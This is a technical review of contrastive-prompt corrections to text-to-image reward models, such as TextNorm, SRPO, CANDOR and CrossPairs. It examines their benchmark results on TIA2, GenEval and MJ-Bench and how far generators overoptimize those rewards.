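| Prompt | Image 1, score | Image 1, share | Image 2, score | Image 2, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a deer and an orange | 1.750 | 0.36 | 0.377 | 0.20 |
| a deer | −0.028 | 0.06 | 1.097 | 0.41 |
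| a deer and two oranges | 0.867 | 0.15 | −0.906 | 0.06 |
| a deer-like orange | 1.454 | 0.26 | 0.125 | 0.16 |
| an orange-like deer | 1.023 | 0.17 | 0.225 | 0.17 |

The requested prompt gets a share of 0.36 on image 1 and 0.20 on image 2. The lower figure is exactly the chance level for five prompts, but ImageReward gives "a deer" twice the share of any other prompt on image 2, as it should if the orange is missing. A share near 1/(m + 1) can therefore mean either that the model scores all the prompts about equally or that it scores one of the alternatives well above the rest. The full list of scores is needed to distinguish these cases.

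Image 2 also shows why the temperature τ matters. The requested prompt scores 0.24 above the average of the four alternatives but 0.72 below "a deer". These scores would count as mild support for the image with a large τ and as strong evidence against it with a small τ.

PickScore needs a different temperature because its scores here all lie between 0.207 and 0.236. With τ = 1, the requested prompt's share is 0.202 on image 1 and 0.201 on image 2, so the correction removes nearly all the differences. With τ = 0.01, the shares are 0.305 and 0.311. The raw scores put image 1 ahead, 0.232 to 0.228, and the correction reverses that order, mainly because PickScore scores "a deer and two oranges" highest on image 1.

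Kim and colleagues present the two images as cases where other models score the image-text match more accurately than PickScore. That would be consistent with image 1 showing one orange and image 2 showing none. If so, the correction made PickScore worse on this pair.

To fix this, they combine reward models by calculating the share separately for ImageReward and PickScore and averaging the two. With the temperatures above, the averages are 0.33 for image 1 and 0.26 for image 2, so image 1 is ahead again. A second version penalizes disagreement by subtracting λ times the variance of the shares. For two models this variance can't exceed 0.25, and for image 2 it is only 0.003, so λ has to be large before mild disagreement affects the ranking.

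### The TIA2 benchmark

To measure whether the correction helps, Kim and colleagues created TIA2, short for Text-Image Alignment Assessment. It has 27,500 images, 50 for each of 550 prompts, all from the generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. Three annotators judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority decided the label. About 42% of the images were labeled as matching.

The prompts form three sets:

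- The comprehensive set has 100 varied prompts from existing collections, including requests for particular styles, places and colours.
- The counting set has 150 prompts, one for each number from one to six with each of 25 kinds of object.
- The composition set has 300 prompts, one for every pair of those 25 objects, such as "a realistic photo of a deer and a truck".

The composition set's name is misleading here. Its prompts require only that two things appear in the picture, and don't specify attributes for them or a relation between them, so a bag-of-words scorer could do well.

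The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good image scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is chance. Kim and colleagues calculated it separately for each prompt, so it measures how well the reward ranks images for the same prompt, which is how best-of-n selection uses it.

| Scorer | Comprehensive | Counting | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
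| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm, with both reward models | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

TextNorm is best on all three sets, and its lead is largest on counting. That makes sense, because the alternatives for counting are the same prompt with other numbers, which include the mistakes a generator makes.

The results for single prompts vary a lot more. For six airplanes, AUROC was 0.33 with PickScore, 0.14 with ImageReward and 0.98 with TextNorm. The correction can also make a good score worse. For one automobile, both reward models separated the images almost perfectly, at 1.00 and 0.94, but TextNorm scored 0.08. These extreme values probably come from prompts where only one or two of the 50 images have a different label from the rest, so a single image can decide the result.

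### How much the contrasts contribute

Unlike PickScore, TextNorm in the table above uses contrasting prompts and a second reward model. An ablation adds these one at a time to give some idea of what each contributes. The figures are averages over all of TIA2. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is another measure of how well a score separates good images from bad.

| Version | AUROC | AUPRC |
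|---|---|---|
| PickScore alone | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| With random prompts as alternatives | 0.641 | 0.540 |
| With alternatives written by a language model | 0.780 | 0.704 |
| The same, plus ImageReward | 0.822 | 0.752 |

Written contrasts raise PickScore's AUROC by 0.016, and adding ImageReward in an ensemble raises it by another 0.042, nearly three-quarters of the total gain. The AUPRC gains are more even, with 0.035 from the contrasts and 0.048 from the ensemble.

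Neither comparison shows how much the contrasting prompts contribute, because the ablation doesn't test an average of PickScore and ImageReward without them. If that average also reached 0.82, the contrasting prompts would add nothing to it. They might also help ImageReward more than PickScore, in which case they account for part of the 0.042 difference.

The tuning also favours TextNorm. Kim and colleagues adjusted the temperature and the disagreement penalty on TIA2 itself, though they describe the tuning as light. They also used the plain average for the composition set and the penalised version for the other two. An improvement of 0.016 is small enough that these choices could account for much of it, and only a test on new prompts would show how much remains.

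The drop to 0.641 with random prompts probably happened because a(x) was useful here. Annotators were instructed to reject an image if its quality was poor enough to affect the match, so a score that partly reflects quality helps to predict their labels. Random and written prompts both remove that help by cancelling a(x). Written prompts replace it with information about the specific mistakes to look for, while random prompts add only accidental resemblances, such as how much a picture of two dogs looks like a poster.

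### Selecting and training with the corrected reward

For best-of-n selection, Kim and colleagues generated 16, 64 or 256 images for each of 90 prompts and kept those with the highest reward. With BLIP-2 as the reward, the chosen images got worse as n grew. Some of ImageReward's choices cut off part of an object, and CLIP's choices could look less realistic at high n. People compared the top four images from each method. They judged TextNorm's images the better match to the prompt two to three times as often as they did ImageReward's or PickScore's, while the image quality of TextNorm's choices was similar or slightly lower.

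Two further experiments changed the generator. In supervised fine-tuning, the generator made 100 images for each prompt and trained on the ten with the highest reward, with more weight on higher-scoring images. In reinforcement learning, it repeatedly made new images and trained on them. The researchers also used the reward to choose when to stop training. They kept the earliest version of the generator with the largest number of images that outscored the original generator's, so a flawed reward could both skew the training and lead them to stop at the wrong point.

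| Use of the reward | Match with the prompt, judged by people | Image quality, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | TextNorm wins two to three times as often as it loses | similar or slightly lower |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about twice as many wins for TextNorm | similar or slightly better |
| Reinforcement learning | a larger lead for TextNorm | lower |

Each fine-tuning comparison covered 60 sets of four images and used three annotators. The generators trained on 30 prompts, and the 60 sets appear to come from those prompts, two sets for each. All 30 belong to TIA2, which the researchers had used to tune TextNorm. The result is good evidence that the combined reward improves images for prompts it was tuned for, but little evidence that it does so for new prompts. It is also little evidence about the effect of contrasting prompts alone, because the competing generators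 each trained on a single reward model.

Kim and colleagues suspect that image quality fell under reinforcement learning because TIA2's annotators mainly judged how well images matched the prompt. A more direct cause may be that a(x) cancels in the formula, so a blurred picture of a deer and an orange can get the same share as a sharp one. Reinforcement learning also changes the generator more than the other two methods do, so it has more opportunity to reduce quality without lowering the reward. The obvious repair would be to add back a separate quality score, and Kim and colleagues also suggest training on more than one objective.

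### Faults that contrasting prompts miss

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied overoptimization with other rewards by training the generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps. The reward was the preference score HPS, an object detector, a VLM that judges how well the image matches the prompt, or HPS and the detector together. Each reward mainly improved its own kind of score. Training on HPS produced oversaturated colours and more errors in composition, and that run's scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or the VLM produced plainer scenes and lower scores for beauty.

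Under every reward, some images contained malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining HPS with the detector made training more stable but didn't remove these faults, which is a reason for caution about TextNorm's reliance on an ensemble. In a test on 202 pairs of images, one with such a fault and one without, HPS scored the one without higher in only 108 pairs. ImageReward did better, with an accuracy of 0.68, counting ties as half correct.

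A contrasting prompt probably can't correct this. A bent tennis racket still looks more like "a tennis racket" than "a frying pan", and the bend lowers the score of both prompts. Hong and colleagues instead asked a VLM whether each image contained unrealistic artifacts and used the probability of "no" as an extra reward. This reward picked the image without artifacts with 0.80 accuracy, though the question's wording had been tuned on about 200 similar images. Adding it to HPS during training raised realism on a separate benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Even without this addition, every reward in the study produced a generator that beat the untrained one on that benchmark, so the harm from overoptimization had not yet outweighed the benefit of training.

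Some faults are easier to describe. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a generator trained on HPSv3 received a prompt for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. It added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. The alternative "a person with a chef's hat behind a snowball" should score higher than the original prompt on that image, which would reduce the original prompt's share. But someone has to anticipate the mistake, or use a language model to predict it, before training begins.

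Other faults become visible only by comparison with the original generator. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a generator that drifted towards photorealism even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. The remedy was to compare each new image with one that the original generator made for the same prompt, which contrasts images rather than prompts. Unwanted garbled text is recognisable in a single image, so a direct check is enough.

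### Contrasts in style

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, used a contrast to improve how images look. They add a wanted phrase and an unwanted phrase to the same prompt, for example "Realistic photo" and "CG Render", and train on the difference:

reward(x) = r(x, wanted phrase + c) − r(x, unwanted phrase + c).

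Shen and colleagues call their method Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO). It subtracts two scores that the same reward model gives an image under contrasting prompts, which removes biases that don't depend on the prompt. They report that HPSv2 favours reddish images, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed ones. They argue that averaging several reward models only trades one bias against another, whereas subtraction can cancel a model's own bias.

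They trained the generator FLUX.1-dev with several methods, all using HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2. Trained annotators then rated images for 500 prompts. GenEval automatically checks whether generated images contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

| Training method | HPSv2.1 score | Realism rated "excellent" | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.289 | 8.2% | 0.678 |
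| DanceGRPO, raw score | 0.297 | 5.3% | 0.585 |
| Direct-Align, raw score | 0.294 | 5.9% | 0.668 |
| SRPO, difference of two scores | 0.289 | 38.9% | 0.665 |

DanceGRPO and Direct-Align raised the HPSv2.1 score but lowered realism, which is overoptimization. SRPO left the score unchanged and raised realism nearly fivefold. Direct-Align is the fairest comparison because SRPO is built on it. SRPO also applies the penalty and the reward at different stages of denoising, but a version without this difference was only slightly less realistic. The contrast between prompts therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement.

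GenEval didn't improve, and there was no reason to expect it to. Both phrases accompany the same description of the scene, so the part of the score that depends on objects and positions largely cancels along with the bias. What the reward measures depends on the choice of contrast. Contrasting "a black mug" with "a red mug" would reward colour, and contrasting "photo" with "render" rewards realism.

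The method also depends on how common the prompt's words are in the reward model's training data. Shen and colleagues found that common adjectives gave better control than rare ones such as "cyberpunk", which led to grid-like artifacts.

### When the reward model can't tell the prompts apart

This kind of correction cannot supply information that the reward model lacks. A student project for a Stanford reinforcement learning course illustrates this limit with CLIP. Its reward was CLIP's score for the requested prompt minus CLIP's average score for several altered versions of that prompt. TextNorm does nearly the same thing at a high temperature.

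They first tested CLIP on 100 images, each with its true caption and six false ones. CLIP ranked the true caption first in 36.0% of cases, compared with 14.3% for random ranking. Its accuracy was 53.3% on counting and 40.0% on attribute binding. On spatial relations it was right in 6 of 35 cases, compared with 5 expected from random ranking. Subtracting the average changes none of these figures, because it shifts the scores of all seven captions for an image by the same amount. The test therefore measured how much CLIP can contribute to the reward, but not whether the correction improves it.

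The students then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the corrected reward for one pass through 5,600 prompts. The model's score for attribute binding rose from 0.387 to 0.392, and its score for number fell from 0.451 to 0.437. The reward hardly rose during training, so these results probably reflect the short training and CLIP's weakness more than the method. They also come from a single run of a student project, so they deserve little weight.

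### The generator as its own reward model

*CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses the image generator itself to score pictures, instead of a separate reward model. The generator can do this because it learns by removing noise from pictures. The score is based on its error in estimating known noise added to a finished picture. An earlier method rewarded small errors because they might suggest that the picture fits the prompt.

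The error in the noise estimate depended mostly on how simple the picture was. Among images made for the same GenEval prompt, the estimate's accuracy had a correlation of −0.75 with the picture's complexity. Scoring images by this accuracy ranked a correct image above an incorrect one in only 48% of pairs. When Lee and colleagues trained a generator on this score, its images became simpler and its GenEval result fell from 0.69 to 0.47.

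CANDOR compares the error with the prompt to the error without one:

reward(x, c) = log error(x, no prompt) − log error(x, c).

A detailed picture is harder to clean up in either case, but a factor that multiplies both errors cancels, so the reward measures how much the prompt helps. This reward picked the better image in 60% of pairs on GenEval prompts and 63% on prompts that ask for written text.

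Lee and colleagues also replaced the empty prompt with another prompt chosen at random from the same benchmark. The figures were then 62% and 61%, about the same as with the empty prompt. Random prompts did serious harm in TextNorm's ablation because PickScore already separated good images from bad, so the correction could make it worse. CANDOR starts from a score at chance, and nearly all of its benefit comes from removing the effect of complexity, which any reference prompt can do.

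CANDOR's ablation tests an empty prompt and a random one, neither of which is a contrasting prompt in the strict sense. With either, an image for "a black mug with red liquid" is still rewarded for containing any mug. Using "a red mug with black liquid" instead would cancel the reward for the mug and leave only the reward for the arrangement of colours. This would test binding more precisely, but a picture with no mug could then earn a middling reward instead of a low one. Combining an empty prompt with a few close contrasts might avoid both problems.

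Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with CANDOR as the only reward raised the accuracy of written text from 0.63 to 0.70 and the average ImageReward score from 0.91 to 1.09. The GenEval score, which measures composition, rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. When set to follow its prompts more strongly, an option most generators offer, the original generator scored 0.69 on GenEval and 0.64 on text accuracy. The gain in text is much more convincing than the gain in composition, possibly because Lee and colleagues trained on prompts that ask for written text.

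*Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) uses contrasting prompts in the generator's training objective. A language model alters an image's caption to describe a visibly different picture. The method then applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the two captions for the same image, instead of to two images for one caption. One version uses the preference between captions in direct preference optimization, which trains the generator without a separate reward model.

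## Training on contrasting prompts, and whether better probe scores bring better images

Training on contrasting prompts might give a reward model information it lacks, which subtracting scores can't do. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried this on CLIP in 2022. To train NegCLIP, they added false captions, made by reordering the words of the true ones, to the training batches, so that using word order would help the model match images to captions.

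### False captions and harmless rewordings

In this kind of training, every edited caption is false. A model can therefore lower its loss by learning to recognise edited captions and scoring them low, whether or not the edit changed the meaning. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested for this with 56,191 images. Each has an original caption, a false one and a harmless rewording:

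- Replacement: "cutting board next to pan", "cutting board far from pan", "cutting board near pan".
- Swap: "the crouched cat and the open door", "the open cat and the crouched door", "the open door and the crouched cat".

Passing requires both true captions to score above the false one, as in SugarCrepe++. Random scores pass a third of the time. Brittleness is the share of images for which the false caption scores between the two true ones. The table shows accuracy without the rewording before each arrow and accuracy with it after the arrow. All figures are percentages.

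| Version of CLIP | Replacements | Swaps | Brittleness, replacements | Brittleness, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.6 → 46.8 | 60.5 → 49.6 | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 → 52.1 | 70.9 → 56.7 | 21.5 | 26.4 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 → 48.9 | 72.0 → 61.1 | 40.1 | 21.6 |
| New model, false captions only | 73.9 → 55.7 | 74.3 → 60.5 | 21.0 | 25.1 |
| New model, false captions and rewordings | 69.0 → 58.0 | 73.2 → 61.1 | 16.9 | 22.9 |
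| Humans (estimate) | 97 → 97 | 100 → 100 | 0 | 0 |

The objection best fits DAC-LLM, a version of CLIP trained on false captions and on freely written true ones. It leads the original CLIP by 26 points on replacements, but by only 2 when the rewording also counts. Its average scores also suggest that it detects edits, since harmless rewordings score about as low (0.131) as false captions (0.134), while original captions score 0.160.

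NegCLIP does better on this test. It keeps 5.3 of its 7.0-point lead over CLIP on replacements and 7.1 of its 10.4-point lead on swaps. Its brittleness rises on swaps, the kind of edit it trained on, but falls slightly on replacements. So NegCLIP probably learned something about meaning as well as about edits.

Kamath and colleagues then added rewordings to the training data. They used Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to reword each of 591,753 COCO captions, and a rule-based program to produce a false version of each. Compared with training on false captions alone, this raised the accuracy measure that includes rewordings by 2.3 points on replacements and 0.6 on swaps, and reduced brittleness on both. The gains were modest, and the model remained far below the human level. Training on rewordings without false captions caused the opposite problem, because the model learned that edits never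 matter.

If a reward model scores edited captions lower in general, that penalty belongs to b(c), the part of the score that depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect best-of-n selection. A model that learned only this penalty from its training will choose images no better than before. The penalty does more harm when scores for different prompts have to be comparable, as when someone filters web images with a fixed threshold. DAC-LLM scores even the original captions far below CLIP's 0.234, so a threshold chosen for CLIP would discard many good pairs.

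### CrossPairs

Su and colleagues applied the idea to a reward model. They call their shared-image training pairs CrossPairs, and use the Bradley-Terry formula with the prompts in the places that the images normally have:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, c_true) − r(x, c_false)).

CrossPairs need no additional output layer or separate loss. Su and colleagues mixed 37,444 of them, converted from five existing datasets, with 119,765 human preference pairs from ImageRewardDB. CrossPairs make up about 24% of the 157,209 training pairs. Training is otherwise the same as for the preference-only version of Qwen3-2B.

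In a CrossPair, the image part of the score cancels but the prompt part, b(c), remains. CrossPairs therefore constrain b(c), unlike preference pairs, and can repair a head that favours certain wordings for no reason. But they also let the model learn which wordings tend to be false. This shortcut doesn't work in ColorSwap, because each caption is true of one picture and false of another. It might work in the photographs with inverted relations, since "a cup under a table" sounds less likely than "a cup on a table" even without the picture. Su and colleagues don't test harmless rewordings, so nobody knows how far the objection to NegCLIP applies to their model.

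The table compares the untuned VLM with the two reward models trained from it.

| Test | Untuned Qwen3-2B | Preference pairs only | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (ImageRewardDB) | 55.3% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Winoground | 75.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
| SugarCrepe, additions | 98.2% | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| SugarCrepe, replacements | 94.2% | 88.1% | 92.8% |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 93.4% | 84.4% | 91.9% |
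| CVBench, relations | 87.3% | 78.9% | 74.5% |
| What'sUp | 91.2% | 73.2% | 92.2% |
| CVBench, counting | 60.4% | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| CountBench | 82.8% | 82.9% | 90.2% |
| Average of the eight probes | 85.4% | 78.4% | 85.3% |

The average returns almost exactly to the untuned model's level, with no loss of preference accuracy. The average recovers partly because gains in counting offset remaining losses on the other probes. Both counting scores are well above the untuned model's, which is reasonable after training on more than 10,000 counting pairs. On the six other probes, the average is 90.0% for the untuned model, 80.9% after preference training and 86.8% with CrossPairs, so CrossPairs recover about two-thirds of the loss on those probes.

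CVBench's relations are the exception, with accuracy falling from 78.9% to 74.5% when CrossPairs join the training. This happens even though two of the five sources, with over 16,000 pairs, cover spatial relations, and accuracy on What'sUp, which also tests position, rises 19 points. When Su and colleagues repeated the training with SmolVLM2, CrossPairs raised accuracy on the same CVBench relations from 55.5% to 62.9%. Unreliable spatial labels in the sources are therefore a less likely explanation, because they should lower accuracy with other VLMs too. The fall may be peculiar to Qwen3-2B, or to one training run, since Su and colleagues give no spread between runs for these models.

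SmolVLM2 recovered less overall. CrossPairs raised its average probe score from 69.4% to 73.6%, still below the untuned model's 76.1%, and hardly changed its preference accuracy.

### The same facts as questions and answers

Su and colleagues tested whether any training on these facts would have worked as well. They kept the preference pairs but gave the VLM the same five sources as ordinary question-answering data. For TallyQA, the model had to complete the answer with the right number, and for the two spatial datasets, it had to answer "True" or "False". They trained it on these answers with the usual next-word prediction loss.

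This version averaged 82.2% on the probes, 3.1 points below the CrossPairs version, and its preference accuracy was 65.2%, 1.1 points lower. Its largest deficits were on What'sUp (80.8% against 92.2%) and Winoground (66.6% against 71.6%). It was slightly ahead on CVBench's relations and level on SugarCrepe's additions.

More than half of the improvement over preference-only training therefore comes from the facts themselves, regardless of how they are presented. The rest probably comes from training the reward head directly on the distinctions, as CrossPairs do. Question answering trains the network to produce words, but a separate head produces the reward, so the network can learn to answer "four" without the head learning to use that information.

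Su and colleagues also checked whether the extra data had made the model worse at judging which images people prefer. On 500 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, which neither version was trained on, its choices matched people's 63.6% of the time with CrossPairs and 63.2% without. With 500 pairs the standard error is over 2 points, so this difference is too small to be meaningful. A separate aesthetics predictor rated images from generators trained on the two rewards. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the average score was 6.42 with either reward. For SANA, another open image generator, it was 6.41 with CrossPairs and 6.50 without.

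### A check on generated images

The probes have the same form as the CrossPairs, so a model could score better on them by getting used to the format. Some also take their pictures from the same source. SugarCrepe and one of the spatial training sets both use COCO photographs.

The alignment section of MJ-Bench instead contains pairs of images generated for the same prompt, with human labels for which image matches it better. The mismatches therefore come from image generators rather than from rule-based caption edits. Su and colleagues report accuracy by category, with chance at 50%.

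| Category | Preference pairs only | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 61.0% | 65.7% |
| Attribute | 62.0% | 66.4% |
| Counting | 66.1% | 75.0% |
| Spatial | 67.1% | 75.0% |
| Action | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Overall | 62.4% | 68.0% |

This gain is better evidence than the recovery on the probes. Both images share a prompt, so b(c) cancels, and neither a repaired head nor better detection of false wording can explain the gain. The model must either match images to prompts better or give less weight to looks when the better-looking image matches the prompt less well. Results on actions improved by 6.9 points, even though none of the five sources focuses on them.

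The gain is smaller than the one on What'sUp, and a model with 68% accuracy still misjudges nearly a third of the pairs. Su and colleagues report MJ-Bench figures for only these two models, not for the untuned VLM. The untuned VLM's score would show whether CrossPairs preserved or improved its judgement of generated images.

### Choosing the best of 50 images

Choosing between two images is close to what a reward model does in use, but the aim is better pictures. Su and colleagues used GenEval to test whether the pictures improved. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) has 553 template prompts for six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colour, position, and two objects with different colours. An object detector finds the objects in each picture, and simple rules check their number and position. For colour, a program cuts out each object and replaces its background with grey,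 then the CLIP model ViT-L/14 classifies the colour. An image counts as correct only if it matches everything in the prompt.

For each prompt, Su and colleagues generated 50 images and let each reward model choose one. They did this with SD-Turbo, a faster version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, and with the stronger FLUX.1-Schnell. The table gives the share of chosen images that GenEval accepted.

| Reward model | Average on the probes | SD-Turbo | FLUX.1-Schnell |
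|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-2B with CrossPairs | 85.3% | 64.5% | 78.1% |
| VQAScore | 79.2% | 61.1% | 75.3% |
| UnifiedReward | 77.2% | 62.0% | 74.5% |
| HPSv3 | 76.5% | 62.4% | 75.5% |
| ImageReward | 68.5% | 61.2% | 74.9% |
| CLIP | 68.2% | 57.3% | 75.7% |
| HPSv2 | 66.3% | 57.9% | 71.8% |
| PickScore | 63.8% | 60.0% | 71.6% |

Su and colleagues don't calculate how well probe scores predict the SD-Turbo and FLUX results, but their figures give rank correlations of 0.74 and 0.64, respectively. Without their own model, these fall to 0.61 and 0.46. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The probes seem to have some predictive value, but the evidence is weak.

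Accuracy on human preferences predicts the GenEval results less well than the probe average does. Across the same eight models, its rank correlation with those results is 0.55 for SD-Turbo and 0.14 for FLUX. Without the CrossPairs model, the correlations fall to 0.36 and −0.21. The probe average is therefore probably a better guide than the usual preference test for choosing a reward model for compositional prompts, though seven or eight models are too few to settle that either.

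CLIP is the clearest exception. It scores near chance on Winoground and on both spatial probes, yet it chose images better than every other existing reward model on FLUX, though it chose worst on SD-Turbo. This must be partly because success on GenEval rarely depends on understanding word order. Four of its six tasks require only certain objects, a number or a colour, and a bag-of-words scorer can help with those. Even for "a red mug to the left of a dog", rejecting every picture without a dog raises the success rate.

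Another part of the explanation may be that a probe uses a fixed image, so it can't show whether a reward model scores a prettier wrong picture above a correct one. PickScore and HPSv2, which add training on human taste, have probe averages only slightly below CLIP's, but CLIP beat them by about 4 points on FLUX. FLUX makes few malformed objects, so taste would mostly distract from choosing the correct image. SD-Turbo makes more of them, and taste would help there because a malformed object is both ugly and hard for GenEval's detector to recognise. This fits PickScore's and HPSv2's small lead over CLIP on that generator. The explanation is untested.

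CLIP may also benefit because GenEval uses a CLIP model to identify colours in two tasks, which account for 194 of the 553 prompts. If the reward model gets an image's colour wrong, GenEval's model might make the same error and pass the image. But GenEval used the same model to score SD-Turbo's images, and CLIP came last there, so this can't be the main reason unless the effect is much stronger for FLUX.

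### How large the advantage is

The CrossPairs model leads the best existing reward model by 2.1 points on SD-Turbo and 2.4 on FLUX. Su and colleagues give a standard deviation for each score, calculated from 200 random draws of subsets of the 50 stored images. This standard deviation is zero at n = 50, because there is only one way to choose all 50, and it doesn't include variation from new images or prompts. With 553 prompts, a score near 65% has a standard error of about 2 points. Comparisons between reward models are more precise, since they all chose from the same images, but a lead of 2 points from one set of images is still small.

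The CrossPairs model's lead is more credible because it held on both generators for every n from 4 to 50 and grew with n. The model also led on SANA, with just over 80% at n = 40 against about 76% for UnifiedReward. On Bagel, a stronger generator, it reached about 83%, roughly level with HPSv3.

The improvement is smaller when the compared models differ only in their training data. In best-of-n selection, Su and colleagues' model did only marginally worse without CrossPairs, and not at every n on every generator. Starting from SmolVLM2, training on CrossPairs raised GenEval accuracy for FLUX from 72.1% to 73.7% at n = 50. The question-answering version reached 63.4% on SD-Turbo and 76.9% on FLUX, also ahead of all the existing reward models and about a point behind the CrossPairs version. A 7-point difference on the probes thus corresponded to a difference of only one or two points in GenEval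 accuracy.

Human ratings suggest a closer link. Li and colleagues found that ranking images by VQAScore improved human ratings two to three times as much as ranking them by PickScore or ImageReward, as expected from VQAScore's much higher results on Winoground. On GenEval, by contrast, VQAScore and ImageReward perform almost equally. Li and colleagues' prompts include comparison and negation, where a scorer that only recognises objects should fail more often. Their findings call for some caution because the team includes VQAScore's lead developer.

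A reward model can't choose a correct image if none of the candidates is correct. In *CARINOX*, Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) used ImageReward to select SD-Turbo images and still got pictures that lacked a requested mouse or wooden knife. Their method adjusts each image's random starting noise to raise the reward, then picks the best result. It uses several rewards, chosen for their agreement with human judgements, because they found no single reward that reliably covered every kind of composition. The method raised SD-Turbo's average alignment score on T2I-CompBench++ from 0.39 to 0.57. Because it changes both the search and the reward, this gain doesn't show what better rewards contributed.

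### Training a generator on the reward

The two versions of the reward model differed much more clearly when used for reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the DiffusionNFT algorithm on Pick-a-Pic prompts, with eight images per prompt. When the reward came from the preference-only model, GenEval accuracy fell from about 46% at the tenth iteration to about 39% at the fiftieth. When the reward model's training included CrossPairs, accuracy rose to 61.5%. On SANA, the preference-only reward brought no improvement, while the CrossPairs reward raised accuracy to about 56%.

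The two reward models agree with human preferences equally often, at 66.3%, so the usual test would not have revealed the problem. Best-of-50 selection hardly distinguished them either, plausibly because selection can only choose among pictures the original generator makes, whereas training can move the generator towards pictures it would almost never have made. If the reward model overrates a certain look, training can keep pushing the generator towards that look while it leaves out requested objects or draws the wrong number of them. That would be reward overoptimization, which is consistent with the falling GenEval score.

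Part of the gain may come from recovering what the generator lost under the experiment's settings. Su and colleagues deliberately started from poor images by using only 10 denoising steps and switching off the option that makes a generator follow its prompt more closely. Lee and colleagues measured about 69% on GenEval for the same generator before any reward training, so the 61.5% is below what it can already do under better conditions. The experiment compares rewards fairly, since all of them started from the same point, but it doesn't show that CrossPairs would improve a generator in normal use. Su and colleagues also don't report repeated runs.

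A second benchmark, T2I-CompBench, supports the same conclusion with different judges. On 900 of its prompts, divided equally among colour, position and number, the generator trained with CrossPairs had the highest average score. It led most clearly on position and number, and was about level with the best of the others on colour. The generator trained on the preference-only reward scored lower in all three categories.

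### Is GenEval still a good judge?

Nearly all of these results depend on GenEval's decisions, which were good in 2023. Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 annotations of 1,200 images and found that GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. They also listed its weak spots, including objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same kind and simple drawings.

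*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the check on eight generators, with three annotators per image. The table shows some of its results for the original prompts.

| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | +7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | +10.1 |
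| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | +8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | +17.7 |

GenEval increasingly rejects correct images as generators improve, a problem Kamath and colleagues call benchmark drift. Its detector was trained on COCO photos, which usually show dining tables from above or with chairs around them. When Bagel generated a dining table in a different style, the detector labeled it a bench. Kamath and colleagues also found that GenEval has little room left to measure improvement, because people accepted at least 94.8% of the images from each of the four newest generators when a language model first expanded the prompts.

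*EPIC* (2026), which presents another way to steer generators towards their prompts, reports a similar result. Of 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong, GPT-5.5 judged 190 correct. This audit covered only rejected images and used a model instead of people, so it can't establish GenEval's overall error rate. But it suggests that when a generator is good, most of the images GenEval still rejects may be correct.

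Kamath and colleagues audited only one of the generators that Su and colleagues used, Bagel. The table includes models related to all the others except SANA. The score for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is related to SD-Turbo, is nearly accurate, while the score for FLUX.1-dev, which is related to FLUX.1-Schnell, is 10 points too low. The results for FLUX.1-Schnell are therefore probably less reliable than those for SD-Turbo.

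How much this affects a comparison of reward models depends on the kind of error. Suppose GenEval wrongly rejects a share f of correct images and wrongly accepts a share g of incorrect ones, at random. If p is the true accuracy, then

measured accuracy = g + (1 − f − g) · p.

Every difference between reward models is multiplied by the same factor, 1 − f − g, so their order stays the same. If f is 0.14 and g is zero, which would produce the gap for FLUX.1-dev, a measured lead of 2.4 points corresponds to a true lead of 2.8. Such random errors would make the advantage of CrossPairs look smaller than it is.

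Errors that depend on how a picture looks are a bigger problem. A detector that recognises objects best in their usual form will bias the results toward any reward model that selects typical pictures, and Roy and colleagues found that CLIPScore strongly favours such pictures. This could help CLIP more on FLUX than on SD-Turbo, because GenEval's judgements differ from people's more often on FLUX, and CLIP's two results differ in that direction. Asking people to judge the FLUX images that CLIP and PickScore selected would show whether the exception is real.

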